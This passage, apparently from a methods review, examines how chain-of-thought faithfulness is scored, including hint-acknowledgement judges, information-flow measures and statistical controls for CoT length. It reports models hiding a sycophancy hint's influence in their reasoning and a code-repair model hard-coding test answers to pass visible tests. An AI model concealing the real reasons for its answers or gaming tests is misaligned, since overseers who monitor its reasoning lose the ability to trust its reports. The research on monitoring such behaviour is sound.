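The agreement statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. For the sycophancy hint, both scorers accepted 1,095 CoTs and both rejected 54. The pipeline alone accepted another 883, and Sonnet alone accepted 2.

- Observed agreement: (1,095 + 54) / 2,034 = 0.565
- Share accepted by the pipeline: (1,095 + 883) / 2,034 = 0.972
- Share accepted by Sonnet: (1,095 + 2) / 2,034 = 0.539
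- Expected agreement: 0.972 × 0.539 + 0.028 × 0.461 = 0.537
- Kappa: (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) = 0.06

Kappa is only 0.06 because the pipeline accepted far more CoTs than Sonnet did (1,978 against 1,097), not because the scorers were guessing. With those totals, kappa could not have been higher than 0.064 even if the pipeline had accepted every CoT that Sonnet did, and it accepted all but two of them. Readers can see this overlap only if the researcher publishes the four counts along with kappa.

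### A mention or a reason

The scorers' 885 disagreements about the sycophancy hint split 883 to 2. They would have split roughly in half if both scorers had applied the same criterion and made random mistakes at similar rates. The scorers' instructions suggest that they count different things, although the imbalance could also arise if Sonnet overlooked almost half of the acknowledgements. The regex stage accepts any mention of the professor. Sonnet is instructed to judge whether the hint was "load-bearing" and to reject a CoT that mentions the hint only to dismiss it, question it or verify it independently.

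In a typical disputed case, the model writes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry, and concludes that it also arrives at B. The pipeline accepts this as a mention, but Sonnet rejects it because the CoT does not give the professor's opinion as a reason. Young considers both readings defensible. Which one to use depends on the claim. A mention is enough for a monitor that only flags transcripts for a person to check. Someone who wants to learn from the CoT why the model chose B needs the stricter criterion. The answer changed when the hint was added, so a CoT that presents the professor's agreement as a coincidence is misleading.

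Young concludes that the gap between scorers reflects different constructs and not measurement error. That is convincing for the sycophancy hint but not for all the disagreements. The panel in the pipeline used the same "load-bearing" prompt as Sonnet, so the two disagreed about how to apply a single criterion. In the 722 cases that only Sonnet accepted, the regex stage had found nothing and the panel had answered no where Sonnet answered yes. Sonnet accepted 40% of all the CoTs that the panel rejected. For the metadata hint it accepted almost half, including one that merely called an answer consistent with "the expected format".

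Some of these differences may be due to how much text each judge could read. The panel saw only the first 4,000 characters of the reasoning (roughly 1,000 tokens), while the median CoT length ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens across models. Sonnet saw up to 8,000 characters, with the middle removed from longer CoTs. OLMo-3.1-32B had a median of 3,290 tokens, so the cut may explain part of its rise from ninth place to third. The cut can't explain the result for the sycophancy hint, because acknowledgements that the panel missed would add to the 2 cases, not the 883.

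The published regex results are also inconsistent. Weighting the rates for the five hint types by their numbers of cases gives 81.9%, not the published overall rate of 74.4%. The pipeline and Sonnet counts do add up to their published totals, so the comparison between those two is safer. Young also had no human labels, and agreement between scorers can't show which is right.

### Measuring the flow of information

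All three scorers judge the wording of the CoT. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) instead measures where the answer gets its information. It defines a CoT as faithful if the information behind the answer passes from the prompt through the CoT, with no direct path from the prompt to the answer. For this to hold, the CoT must contain enough to determine the answer (sufficiency), the prompt must add nothing further once the CoT is known (completeness), and changing the CoT must change the answer (necessity).

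| Measure | Property | What it computes | More faithful if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Sufficiency | How uncertain a separate model is about the answer after reading the CoT | Lower |
| KL-DE | Completeness | How far the answer probabilities move when the answer cannot draw directly on the prompt | Lower |
| KL-Nec | Necessity | How far they move when the answer cannot draw on the CoT | Higher |
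| Grad-DE | Completeness | The prompt's share of the answer's sensitivity to small changes | Lower |
| Grad-Nec | Necessity | The CoT's share of that sensitivity | Higher |

Entropy is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, summed over the possible answers. It is 2 bits when four options are equally likely, and 0.24 bits when one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each.

The two KL measures use masking, which stops the answer tokens from drawing on part of the earlier text. They compare the original probabilities *p* with the masked probabilities *q* using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*q*). If a model chooses between two options with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and masking the prompt makes the probabilities equal, the divergence is 0.53 bits. Masking the prompt blocks only its direct route to the answer. The hidden states at the CoT tokens already contain information from the prompt,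 so a hint can still reach the answer through them without appearing in the text of the CoT.

For the gradient measures, the researchers calculate how strongly a tiny change to each token's input vector would affect the model's error on the answer. If these sensitivities add up to 2 for the prompt, 5 for the CoT and 3 for the answer, Grad-DE is 2/10, or 0.2, and Grad-Nec is 5/10, or 0.5.

To validate the measures, Jia and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B on GPQA questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four language models judged whether each CoT acknowledged the hint's influence. By this standard, 89.4% of Qwen's CoTs were faithful and 54.3% of DeepSeek's, so a good measure should rate Qwen as more faithful. Only the entropy and gradient measures did. KL-Nec rated DeepSeek as more faithful, and the difference was statistically significant.

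KL-DE had a further problem in a model trained to repair code, where its value depended heavily and erratically on the model's confidence. When a model gives B a probability near 1 before masking, the divergence is roughly log₂(1/*q*), where *q* is the probability of B after masking. The divergence is about 10 bits if *q* is 0.001 and 13 bits if *q* is 0.0001, although B has become very unlikely in both cases. Jia and colleagues therefore use the gradient measures as their main ones.

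### Validating one proxy against another

The comparison of Qwen with DeepSeek is weak support for the measures that passed. Two models can be ranked in only two ways, so a measure unrelated to faithfulness has an even chance of ranking them correctly. A statistically significant result shows that the models differ on the measure, but the difference may come from something other than faithfulness, such as how much they write. For example, Grad-Nec sums sensitivities over every token of the CoT, so a longer CoT can raise it.

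KL-Nec's failure is also hard to interpret. Acknowledging a hint is evidence of completeness, but KL-Nec is meant to measure necessity, which Jia and colleagues describe as logically independent of completeness. A CoT that acknowledges the professor's hint but has no effect on the answer should score well on acknowledgement and badly on necessity. The reversed order could therefore mean that KL-Nec is faulty, or that it correctly measures a property other than completeness.

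Validating one proxy against another is difficult because two proxies that agree may share a flaw, and a disagreement doesn't show which is wrong. The standard in this case also depends on the scorer. In Young's data, Qwen3.5-27B leads OLMo-3.1-32B by 27 points under the pipeline's scoring and trails it by almost 13 under Sonnet's. This change of about 40 points is larger than the 35-point gap in the validation.

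The team's code-repair experiment is better evidence. They trained a small Gemma model with ordinary reinforcement learning and with four modified versions of it. The model learned to pass the visible tests by hard-coding their answers in a lookup table, and a simple text rule can check whether the table also appears in the CoT. The three training methods for which the table appeared in the CoT much more often also had lower Grad-DE than the other two.

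Other comparisons find that faithfulness measures are only loosely related. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained models to do better on one measure and checked whether they also improved on others. They left out hint acknowledgement because it is very sensitive to the scorer. Among four measures that alter the CoT and look at the answer, training on one also improved another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on another. If the measures were unrelated, about 36 would be expected on each dataset. Training models to change their answer when a mistake is inserted into the CoT made them less stable under harmless paraphrases in 8 of 12 cases.

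Even measures computed from the same hidden states can diverge. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state down into a small number of active features. They measured how many features are active both when a model answers directly and when it answers after a chain of thought, and how much the answer's probability falls when these shared features are removed. Of the cases with above-median overlap, 54% had an above-median effect on the answer, only slightly more than the 50% expected if the two measures were unrelated.

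A less circular test uses cases where researchers already know the faithful explanation. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, edited one copy of a model to treat Berlin as the capital of France and another to treat London as the capital. Both should deny that Paris is the capital, but an explanation that names Berlin is faithful only to the first copy. The researchers then calculated how often each measure scored the faithful explanation higher, where chance would give 0.5.

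The test covered four tasks and two models. Paraphrasing was the most reliable measure. It scored above 0.5 in all eight measurements, though the result was significant in only five. On the task that required several steps of reasoning, no measure did significantly better than chance. Filler Tokens, which Zaman and Srivastava later used to defend CoTs that omit a hint, scored 0.824 with a Qwen model and 0.280 with a Gemma model on the same fact-checking task. Yes-or-no versions of the measures scored far lower, but they often tie, and the calculation counts ties as failures.

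The known answers in this test are also somewhat uncertain. In the main experiments, the researchers edited the models by putting the new facts in the prompt. On an analogy task, the edited models assigned the supposedly faithful explanation a lower probability than the unfaithful one in more than half of the pairs, so the edits may not have worked.

### Choosing a scorer and reporting the result

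Young recommends applying at least two scorers to the same data. This is cheap, since Sonnet's verdicts on all 10,276 cases cost $48.99, or about half a cent each. The scorers should differ in their criterion, because two language models with the same prompt may share the same biases. Researchers should also publish the full judge prompt and say how much of each CoT the judge saw. Without the prompt, a reader who sees that 69.7% of CoTs are "faithful" can't know that a CoT counts as unfaithful if it mentions the hint and then checks it independently.

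People can label a sample, but only for questions that the text can answer, such as whether a CoT mentions the professor or gives the professor's opinion as a reason. They can't see whether the CoT matches the computation inside the model, which is why Sun and colleagues doubt that human evaluation of faithfulness is sound. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) lists two recent attempts to provide a standard. One uses CoTs labelled by experts, and the other uses tasks whose output reveals which intermediate steps the model must have computed. The second avoids human judgement but works only for such tasks. Labellers should not treat a correct answer as a sign of a faithful CoT, because *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) found only a weak association between the two.

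The most useful CoTs to label are those on which the scorers disagree. Suppose people check 100 of the 883 disputed sycophancy cases and side with the pipeline in 20. Applying that share to all 883 adds about 177 acknowledgements to the 1,095 on which both scorers agree, which gives a rate of about 63%. This assumes that the scorers are right where they agree, so a few of those cases need checking too.

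Where no such labels exist, Young suggests reporting a range, such as 69.7% to 82.6%. This is more honest than reporting either number alone, but the range is not a confidence interval, and its two ends can measure different things. For the sycophancy hint, the range would be 54% to 97%, but it is more informative to report that about 97% of the CoTs mention the professor and that, in Sonnet's judgement, 54% give the professor's opinion as a reason. Among the models, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale is in the top two under both scorers and Seed-1.6-Flash is last under both, so those placings are fairly safe, but the order of Qwen3.5-27B and OLMo-3.1-32B depends on the scorer.

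## Adding a control and reading the change

Even when the scoring is sound, a proxy can correlate with an outcome only because a third factor affects both. Hard problems, for example, tend to produce both long chains of thought and wrong answers, so length can correlate with errors even if writing more doesn't cause them. The usual remedy is to control for difficulty by estimating how closely length and errors are related among problems of equal difficulty. The result is easy to misread, because the correlation may drop either because it was spurious or because the control removed a real effect, and the drop alone doesn't show which.

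### Partial and semi-partial correlation

The figures below are invented. A model attempts each of four problems ten times.

| Problem | Difficulty | Average CoT length | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Easy | 200 tokens | 2 |
| B | Easy | 400 tokens | 1 |
| C | Hard | 800 tokens | 6 |
| D | Hard | 1,000 tokens | 7 |

Length and errors correlate at 0.93. To control for difficulty, we first predict both from difficulty alone. The best prediction is the average for that difficulty, which is 300 tokens and 1.5 errors for easy problems and 900 tokens and 6.5 errors for hard ones. We then subtract the predictions from the actual figures. The remainders, or residuals, are −100, +100, −100 and +100 for length, and +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5 for errors. The products of each pair add up to zero, so the residuals don't correlate. Statisticians call this subtraction residualising, and the correlation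 between the two sets of residuals is the partial correlation.

A formula gives the same result from three ordinary correlations. Let *a* be the correlation between proxy and outcome, *b* the correlation between proxy and control, and *c* the correlation between outcome and control. Rescale all three variables to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, which leaves their correlations unchanged. The best straight-line prediction of the proxy *x* from the control *z* is then *bz*, and the best prediction of the outcome *y* is *cz*. The residuals *x* − *bz* and *y* − *cz* have an average product of *a* − *bc* − *bc* + *bc* = *a* − *bc*, and their variances are 1 − *b*² and 1 − *c*². Dividing the average product by the square root of the two variances multiplied together gives

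partial correlation = (*a* − *bc*) / √((1 − *b*²)(1 − *c*²)).

The semi-partial correlation removes the control from the proxy but leaves the outcome as it was:

semi-partial correlation = (*a* − *bc*) / √(1 − *b*²).

The square of the semi-partial correlation is the proxy's incremental prediction, which is the extra share of the variation in the outcome that a linear model accounts for when it includes the proxy as well as the control. *Meaningful Associations Redux*, a guide to effect sizes for research on adolescent brain development, recommends the semi-partial correlation for models with several predictors.

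### Four invented cases

| Case | Proxy and outcome (*a*) | Proxy and control (*b*) | Outcome and control (*c*) | Partial | Semi-partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 3 | −0.30 | 0.70 | −0.80 | +0.61 | +0.36 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

In Case 1, the proxy is CoT length, the outcome is the error rate and the control is difficulty. Difficulty alone would produce a correlation of 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 between length and errors. That leaves 0.04 of the original 0.40, and dividing by 0.64 gives a partial correlation of 0.06. Difficulty accounts for 36% of the variation in errors, and adding length raises this to 36.25%.

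A control can also strengthen a signal, which statisticians call suppression. In Case 2, the outcome is the number of steps in a textbook solution, and the control is the number of tokens the model uses to restate the question. Restating adds to the CoT's length but is unrelated to the number of steps, so removing it leaves a better measure, and the correlation rises from 0.30 to 0.42. Length alone accounts for 9% of the variation in steps, while length and restating together account for 17.6%. A researcher who kept only controls that correlate with the outcome would have excluded this one.

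In Case 3, the outcome is accuracy and the control is again difficulty. Longer CoTs go with lower accuracy across all problems (a correlation of −0.30), but with higher accuracy among problems matched for difficulty (+0.61). For example, accuracy might rise from 90% to 95% on easy problems as the CoT grows from 300 to 600 tokens, and from 40% to 55% on hard problems as it grows from 1,500 to 2,500. The pooled correlation is negative mainly because hard problems have the longest CoTs and lower accuracy. Both correlations correctly describe the comparisons they measure. Real signals can change sign in the same way when researchers adjust for the length of the text.

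Case 3 also shows why it matters which statistic a paper reports. Difficulty accounts for 64% of the variation in accuracy. Length accounts for 37% of the remaining 36% (0.61² ≈ 0.37), which is only 13% of the total variation (0.36² ≈ 0.13).

Case 4 is Case 1 with a poor measure of difficulty. The difference between 0.06 and 0.27 comes entirely from noise in the control.

### One set of correlations, three causal diagrams

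The calculation in Case 1 is the same whatever the control is. Suppose three researchers each use a different third variable but find the same pairwise correlations of 0.40, 0.60 and 0.60 between length, errors and that variable. In the table, an arrow runs from a cause to its effect, and every diagram also has an arrow from length to errors. The "true effect" is the change in errors, in standard deviations, that lengthening the CoTs by one standard deviation would cause.

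| Control | Role | Diagram | True effect of length on errors | Effect estimated with the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the problem | Confounder | length ← difficulty → errors | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Slips in the written working | Mediator | length → slips → errors | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| A judge's rating of how confused the text seems | Collider | length → rating ← errors | 0.40 | 0.06 |

Difficulty is a confounder, a common cause of the other two variables. Controlling for it removes an association that is not an effect of length, so the drop corrects the estimate of that effect.

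Slips are a mediator between length and errors, because a longer text gives the model more chances to slip, and slips lead to wrong answers. Length has an effect of 0.06 on errors directly and 0.34 through slips. Controlling for slips removes the larger part, so it would be wrong to conclude from the drop that length is harmless. The adjusted figure still shows whether length does harm in ways other than through slips, provided that nothing else causes both slips and errors.

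The confusion rating is a collider, a common effect of length and errors. It does not cause the errors, so there is no good reason to control for it, and doing so distorts a correct figure. For example, if length and errors were uncorrelated but each correlated at 0.60 with the rating, controlling for the rating would give a correlation of −0.36 / 0.64 = −0.56. Among texts with the same high rating, short texts are usually rated high because they contain errors, and correct texts because they are long, so length and errors appear negatively correlated.

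Researchers can't tell these situations apart using any statistic calculated from the three correlations. *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* (2000) notes that mediation and confounding are statistically identical and can be distinguished only on conceptual grounds. The direction of the change doesn't help either. *Confounding and collinearity in regression analysis* points out that an association may shrink, grow or change sign without the added variable being a confounder. Researchers need other evidence, such as the order of events. An author fixes a problem's difficulty before the model writes anything, so difficulty can't be a result of the CoT. But if difficulty is measured using the model's own results, the measure may depend on what the model wrote.

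### Good and bad controls

Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, use 18 small diagrams to show when adding a variable brings a regression estimate closer to the causal effect. Under their rule, a set of controls must block every non-causal path between the presumed cause and the outcome, leave the causal paths alone, and open no new non-causal path. A confounding path begins with an arrow pointing into the presumed cause, as in length ← difficulty → errors, and controlling for a variable along the path blocks it. A path through a collider is already blocked, and controlling for the collider opens it. Controlling for a consequence of a variable partly controls for the variable itself, so controlling for a rating of how messy the working looks will remove part of an effect that runs through slips.

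A well-known example of a collider comes from epidemiology. Infants of smokers die more often than infants of non-smokers, but among infants with low birth weight the relationship reverses. Birth weight also depends on birth defects and malnutrition, so a small infant whose mother doesn't smoke is more likely to have one of these problems, which can be fatal. This probably explains the reversal, rather than any protective effect of smoking.

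*Practical challenges in mediation analysis* explains that the same bias can arise without any regression, from the choice of cases alone. The standard hint experiment risks this because it keeps only the questions on which the model switched its answer. A switch is more likely when the hint is persuasive and when the model was unsure of its first answer. Even if the hint's persuasiveness and the model's uncertainty are unrelated across all the questions, they can become negatively related among the switches, since a weak hint tends to succeed only when the model was unsure. A researcher who used those questions to test whether models acknowledge hints less often when unsure might instead be measuring the effect of weak hints.

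Controlling for a variable can introduce bias even if that variable was settled before the proxy. Cinelli and colleagues describe a study of whether one person's civic engagement spreads to another. Their friendship comes before the engagement, but it may depend on how altruistic each person is, and each person's altruism also affects their own engagement. Friendship is then a collider between the two people's altruism. If all four of these links have a strength of 0.7, controlling for friendship gives an estimated effect of −0.32 when the true effect is zero.

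Suppression can also mislead when the question is about causes. Suppose the outcome in Case 2 were the error rate, with the same three correlations. Restating the question makes the CoT longer, so if length caused errors, restating would normally correlate with errors too. It doesn't, which suggests that an unmeasured common cause produces the 0.30 correlation between length and errors. Cinelli and colleagues show that controlling for a variable like restating then increases the bias. Here the estimated effect rises from 0.30 to 0.30 / (1 − 0.70²) = 0.59. The control that made length a better measure of steps would therefore strengthen the false conclusion that length causes errors.

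Researchers who study metacognition, people's judgements of their own thinking, often equalise performance on the underlying task, or adjust for it, before they compare how well people judge themselves. *Confounding in Studies on Metacognition* warns that adjusting for a variable just because it correlates with the effect of interest can as easily add bias as remove it. The same problem arises when someone adjusts for two models' accuracy before comparing how well they predict their own mistakes. *Statistical Control Requires Causal Justification* asks researchers to propose and defend a causal structure before they choose controls, because a bad control can leave an estimate more biased than no control at all.

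### When the control is a poor measure

In Case 4, the researcher has only a rough measure of difficulty, such as one annotator's rating. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that comes from the quantity it is meant to measure, and the rest is noise. At a reliability of 0.5, each correlation with difficulty shrinks by a factor of √0.5, from 0.60 to 0.42. The control then removes only 0.18 from the original 0.40, when it should remove 0.36, and the partial correlation is 0.22 / 0.82 = 0.27. This is more than four times the correct value of 0.06, although length, errors and true difficulty are the same as in Case 1.

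*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths over 120 summer days. Both rise in hot weather, and they correlate at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces this to −0.02. But if the only control is people's ratings of how hot it felt, with a reliability of 0.40, the partial correlation is 0.33 and highly significant. The false association was significant in 92% of 10,000 repetitions of the simulation.

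When difficulty is measured only roughly, a larger sample makes a false positive more likely. Suppose the raw correlation between length and errors was 0.36 and difficulty fully explained it, so that the true partial correlation was zero. Controlling for the rough rating of difficulty would still leave a partial correlation of 0.22. With 50 problems, this would be significant in a standard test at the 5% level about a third of the time, and with 500 problems it would be significant almost always. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that with 30,000 cases, modest correlations of 0.2 and a reliability of 0.4 for both predictors, a test would wrongly find a separate contribution 76% of the time. Raising the reliability to 0.8, which psychologists usually consider acceptable, would still leave an error rate of 25%.

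Two noisy measures of one construct can also each predict an outcome after controlling for the other, because each contains some information that the other lacks. So CoT length and a judge's effort rating may measure the same construct even if each predicts errors after controlling for the other. In an example from Westfall and Yarkoni, two measures of a single construct each have a reliability of 0.8, and the construct correlates at 0.5 with the outcome. With 300 cases, both measures are significant predictors more than 65% of the time.

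Their remedy is structural equation modelling, a form of regression that models measurement error. If several annotators have rated the difficulty of each problem, the researcher can estimate the reliability of the ratings from their agreement. With only one rating, the researcher has to assume a value, and Westfall and Yarkoni recommend trying a range. For the correlations in Case 4, correcting only for noise in the difficulty rating gives the following results.

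| Assumed reliability of the difficulty rating | Corrected partial correlation |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.23 |
| 0.6 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 0.45 | 0.00 |

The claim that length adds information beyond difficulty in this case depends on the rating's reliability being well above 0.5. The correction also assumes that the noise is random. If the annotators judged difficulty partly by how much the model wrote, their errors would correlate with the proxy and the corrected figures would be wrong too.

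Controlling for a perfect measure of difficulty can still leave a spurious correlation between token count and errors if the regression assumes the wrong shape. Suppose problems have difficulty levels from 1 to 4. At the first three levels the model writes 100 tokens and makes no errors, and at level 4 it writes 900 tokens and makes eight errors. Difficulty determines both figures, but a straight line fits neither, and the residuals correlate perfectly. Subtracting the average for each level, as in the example with easy and hard problems, would leave no residuals.

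When researchers report that they controlled for difficulty, the reader needs to know how they measured it and how they adjusted for it. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* warns that authors may write that they "controlled for" a variable when they did not.

### Prediction, causation and measurement

A researcher who reports that length "survives controlling for difficulty" might be claiming that length helps predict errors, causes them, or measures reasoning effort, and each claim needs different evidence.

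A proxy is useful for prediction if it improves on the information its user will actually have, regardless of the causal diagram. In Case 4, the rough difficulty rating alone accounts for 18% of the variation in errors, and adding length raises this to 24%. Length therefore helps a user who has only the rating, even though most of the improvement arises because length captures differences in difficulty that the rating misses. Westfall and Yarkoni's objection applies only if the researcher also claims that length carries information about errors beyond difficulty itself.

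The gain also depends on how the user combines the two measures. Regression finds the best weights, but people often use simpler rules, such as adding the two scores or requiring a minimum on each. *Effects of predictor weighting methods on incremental validity* (2017) studied this for tests used to select job applicants, and found settings where, under such rules, a second test adds nothing or even makes predictions worse. The same happens in Case 1, where difficulty alone correlates at 0.60 with errors. The best weighting of difficulty and length barely improves on this, and adding the two standardised scores lowers the correlation to 0.56.

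A correlation that disappears when a control is added can still be useful. A monitor that has access to a CoT's length but no measure of difficulty can use the raw correlation of 0.40 in Case 1 to decide which answers to check first, because length is a sign of difficulty. This will work much less well on equally hard problems, so the monitor's operators would need to know how much the tasks vary in difficulty.

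A causal claim requires either a defensible causal diagram, with good controls for every confounding path, or an experiment that changes the length directly. An association that survives a single control is weak evidence of causation, since an unmeasured confounder could explain what remains. If the control was a collider, adjusting for it may even have created the association.

A proxy's correlation with an outcome can drop under a control whether the proxy measures its construct well or badly. Suppose harder problems make a model put in more effort, and more effort makes it write more (difficulty → effort → length). Length is then a valid measure of effort, but controlling for difficulty also removes much of the variation in effort. If difficulty completely determined effort, only noise would remain in length, and its correlation with any result of effort would vanish.

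A correlation that survives adjustment for difficulty doesn't prove that length measures reasoning either. Some models get stuck and repeat the same passage until they run out of space. If this happened on easy and hard problems alike, length would predict errors even after a perfect adjustment for difficulty, because the longest CoTs would be the repetitive ones. The adjusted correlation might hold up in every new sample and improve a monitor's predictions without reflecting how much reasoning the model did. To find out what it does reflect, a researcher has to look at the cases behind it, for instance by reading the CoTs that are much longer than the difficulty of their problems predicts.

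### Too many controls

Adding every available control creates problems even when none of the variables is a mediator or a collider. One is overfitting, where a model fits accidents in a particular set of data. Adding a predictor to a linear model never worsens its predictions on the data used to fit it. Even ten columns of random numbers will on average account for about 20% of the variation in 50 outcomes (10/49). Researchers should therefore fit the model on some problems and measure how much the proxy improves prediction on others, keeping all attempts at the same problem in the same group.

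Overfitting can also destroy a real signal. With 50 cases and 49 unrelated controls, the controls can reproduce the proxy exactly, so residualising leaves nothing of it. This can happen in practice when the control is a vector with thousands of entries, such as a numerical summary of the text.

A control can also be too similar to the proxy. Suppose the proxy is CoT length in tokens, the control is CoT length in words, and the two correlate at 0.95. The estimated effect of the proxy becomes about 3.2 times as uncertain (1 / √(1 − 0.95²)), so it takes about ten times as many cases to reach the same precision. Small differences in the data can also reverse the sign of the estimate. If the proxy correlates at 0.40 with the outcome, the partial correlation is +0.23 when the control correlates at 0.35 with the outcome and −0.10 when it correlates at 0.45. Adding the control also changes what the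 proxy measures. Among texts with the same number of words, the number of tokens mostly reflects how the model's vocabulary splits those words, which is not a plausible measure of reasoning.

The choice of controls also gives researchers room to find the result they hoped for. Ten optional controls can be combined in 1,024 ways, and some combinations may give a significant result by chance. *Confounds in “Failed” Replications* gives an example from psychology in which controlling for women's self-confidence with men restored one of the original findings in data from a failed replication. The paper accepts that treating self-confidence as a confounder rests on one reasonable assumption among several, and calls it "one path in the garden of forking paths". But it objects to treating every control as arbitrary, and argues that researchers should openly adjust for a confounder once they have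 demonstrated it.

Choosing the controls from a causal diagram before looking at the results removes most of this freedom. If two diagrams are plausible, the researcher can report the adjusted correlation under each, alongside the raw correlation and the correlations with every control. In a case like Case 1, a reader who believes that the control is a mediator can then use the 0.40.

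## Controlling for how much the model writes

Some researchers count the tokens in a chain of thought to measure how much reasoning a problem required. Others control for that count, because many measures of a text or of hidden states change with length regardless of what the model is doing. If length does measure effort, controlling for it also removes effort from the other measure, so whether the control is appropriate depends on how well length measures effort.

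### Mazes with a known amount of work

To check whether length follows the work a problem requires, researchers need problems where they can count that work. *Performative Thinking?* (Palod, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) used mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. A-star, a standard search algorithm, finds the shortest path through a maze, and the number of operations it performs is an exact measure of the maze's complexity. The team ran A-star on 500,000 mazes, logged every operation, and trained a small transformer from scratch to write out such a log, followed by the path.

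On new mazes from the generator used in training, the model found a valid path 80% of the time, and the length of its logs roughly followed the length of A-star's. The two lengths were only loosely related on mazes from other generators, and for two of those generators they were unrelated. The model solved only 5 out of 100 grids without walls, which should be the easiest, and sometimes wrote until it reached its 32,000-token limit.

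Palod and colleagues conclude that length depends on how far a problem is from the training data, not on how much computation it requires. They never measured that distance, so the evidence that it determines length is thin. They also judge the relationship between length and complexity from scatter plots, partly by whether the model's logs are as long as A-star's. A model that always wrote twice as much as A-star would fail that test, although its lengths would correlate perfectly with complexity. The model they studied was trained only to imitate logs, so it may be a poor guide to models such as DeepSeek-R1, which developers train by rewarding correct answers. Still, the study shows that length can track complexity on familiar problems and stop doing so on unfamiliar ones. Anyone who uses length to measure effort should check that measure on the kind of problem they want to study.

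### Human response times

Most tasks have no equivalent of A-star's operation count, so researchers compare the length of a model's CoT with the time people take to solve the same problem. In 2025, de Varda and colleagues reported in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* that CoT length predicts human response times, both within and across types of problem.

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) extended the comparison to 160 items about everyday situations. Each item gives the beginning and end of a short story and two possible explanations of what happened in between. The study recorded how long people took to choose the better explanation and how many tokens eight models wrote before choosing. There were 120 people, and each answered 40 items.

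Longer items take longer to read, and item length correlated with response time at 0.669. A model may also write more about a longer text, which would make item length a confounder. Arthur therefore reports partial correlations that control for prompt length, with all three quantities on a log scale.

Among the seven reasoning models, the remaining correlations ranged from 0.229 for Qwen3-32B to 0.552 for GPT-OSS-120B. DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model that had to be told to think step by step, still reached 0.197. DeepSeek-R1, built from V3 by adding reasoning training, reached 0.327, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The study is therefore weak evidence that reasoning training makes length a better measure of effort.

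Noise lowers all these figures. Human response times are not perfectly reliable, and Arthur estimates that GPT-OSS-120B accounts for about 35% of the variation that any predictor could explain. Token counts also vary from run to run, so a single run is a poor estimate of how much a model typically writes on a problem. GPT-OSS-20B's correlation was 0.41 with one run per item and 0.55 with the average of 25 runs at the developer's recommended settings.

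The correlations fit the idea that length measures effort, but a model might also write more on items that only resemble hard ones. Arthur argues that the tested items, unlike logic puzzles, have no formal features that reveal their difficulty. That makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the wording of a story can also contain cues. The result may not extend to other tasks. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) compared response times with reasoning tokens on 50 items made of invented words, after adjusting for how easy the items were to tell apart. The association was positive for OpenAI's o4-mini, but the study found no general correspondence across models.

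Even where length tracks human effort, raw token counts can't be equated across models or settings. When Arthur ran GPT-OSS-20B at its low and high settings for reasoning effort, length correlated with response times about equally (0.34 and 0.30), so it can rank problems for one model at one setting. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) proposes replacing the count with the share of tokens whose predictions keep changing until the model's deeper layers. This share doesn't automatically grow with length, but the two can still correlate, for instance if a long CoT ends in easily predicted repetition, so the share needs the same checks.

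### Length and failed steps on the same question

Comparisons between problems mix effort with difficulty. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, avoided this by comparing attempts at the same question. Ten reasoning models answered 300 competition mathematics questions and 198 graduate-level science questions 16 times each. The researchers measured three properties of every CoT:

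- **Length**, in characters.
- **Review ratio**, the share of the text that checks or restates earlier material without making progress, as judged by a language model.
- **Failed-step fraction**, the share of steps that belong to an abandoned line of attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew each CoT as a graph and marked these steps.

They subtracted each question's average from every measure and from correctness, then correlated the residuals.

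Most models were more often correct in their shorter attempts at a question and in those with less review, although Claude did better on mathematics when it reviewed more. The failed-step fraction was the only measure significantly related to errors in all ten models on both sets of questions. Feng and colleagues therefore regard length and review as surface signs of failed attempts.

Comparing attempts at the same question rules out difficulty as an explanation, but leaves others. Nine of the models made their 16 attempts at four different temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and it could affect both length and accuracy. Claude, the exception in the results on review, was also the only model run at a single temperature. The direction of cause is uncertain too, because a model that hasn't found a solution will often keep writing.

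The researchers ran two further tests to establish the cause. In the first, they sampled 64 attempts per question and submitted the one with the lowest failed-step fraction. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, this raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 13 points compared with picking an attempt at random. The result shows that the fraction is a good predictor. The researchers also call it causal evidence, but they only chose among finished attempts and didn't change any of them.

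In the second test, an intervention, the team took CoTs that had led to wrong answers, cut each one off after a failed branch, and let the model continue from there eight times, with the branch left in, deleted, or replaced by a short summary.

| Model and branch | Branch left in | Branch deleted | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
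| GPT-OSS-120B, first | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |
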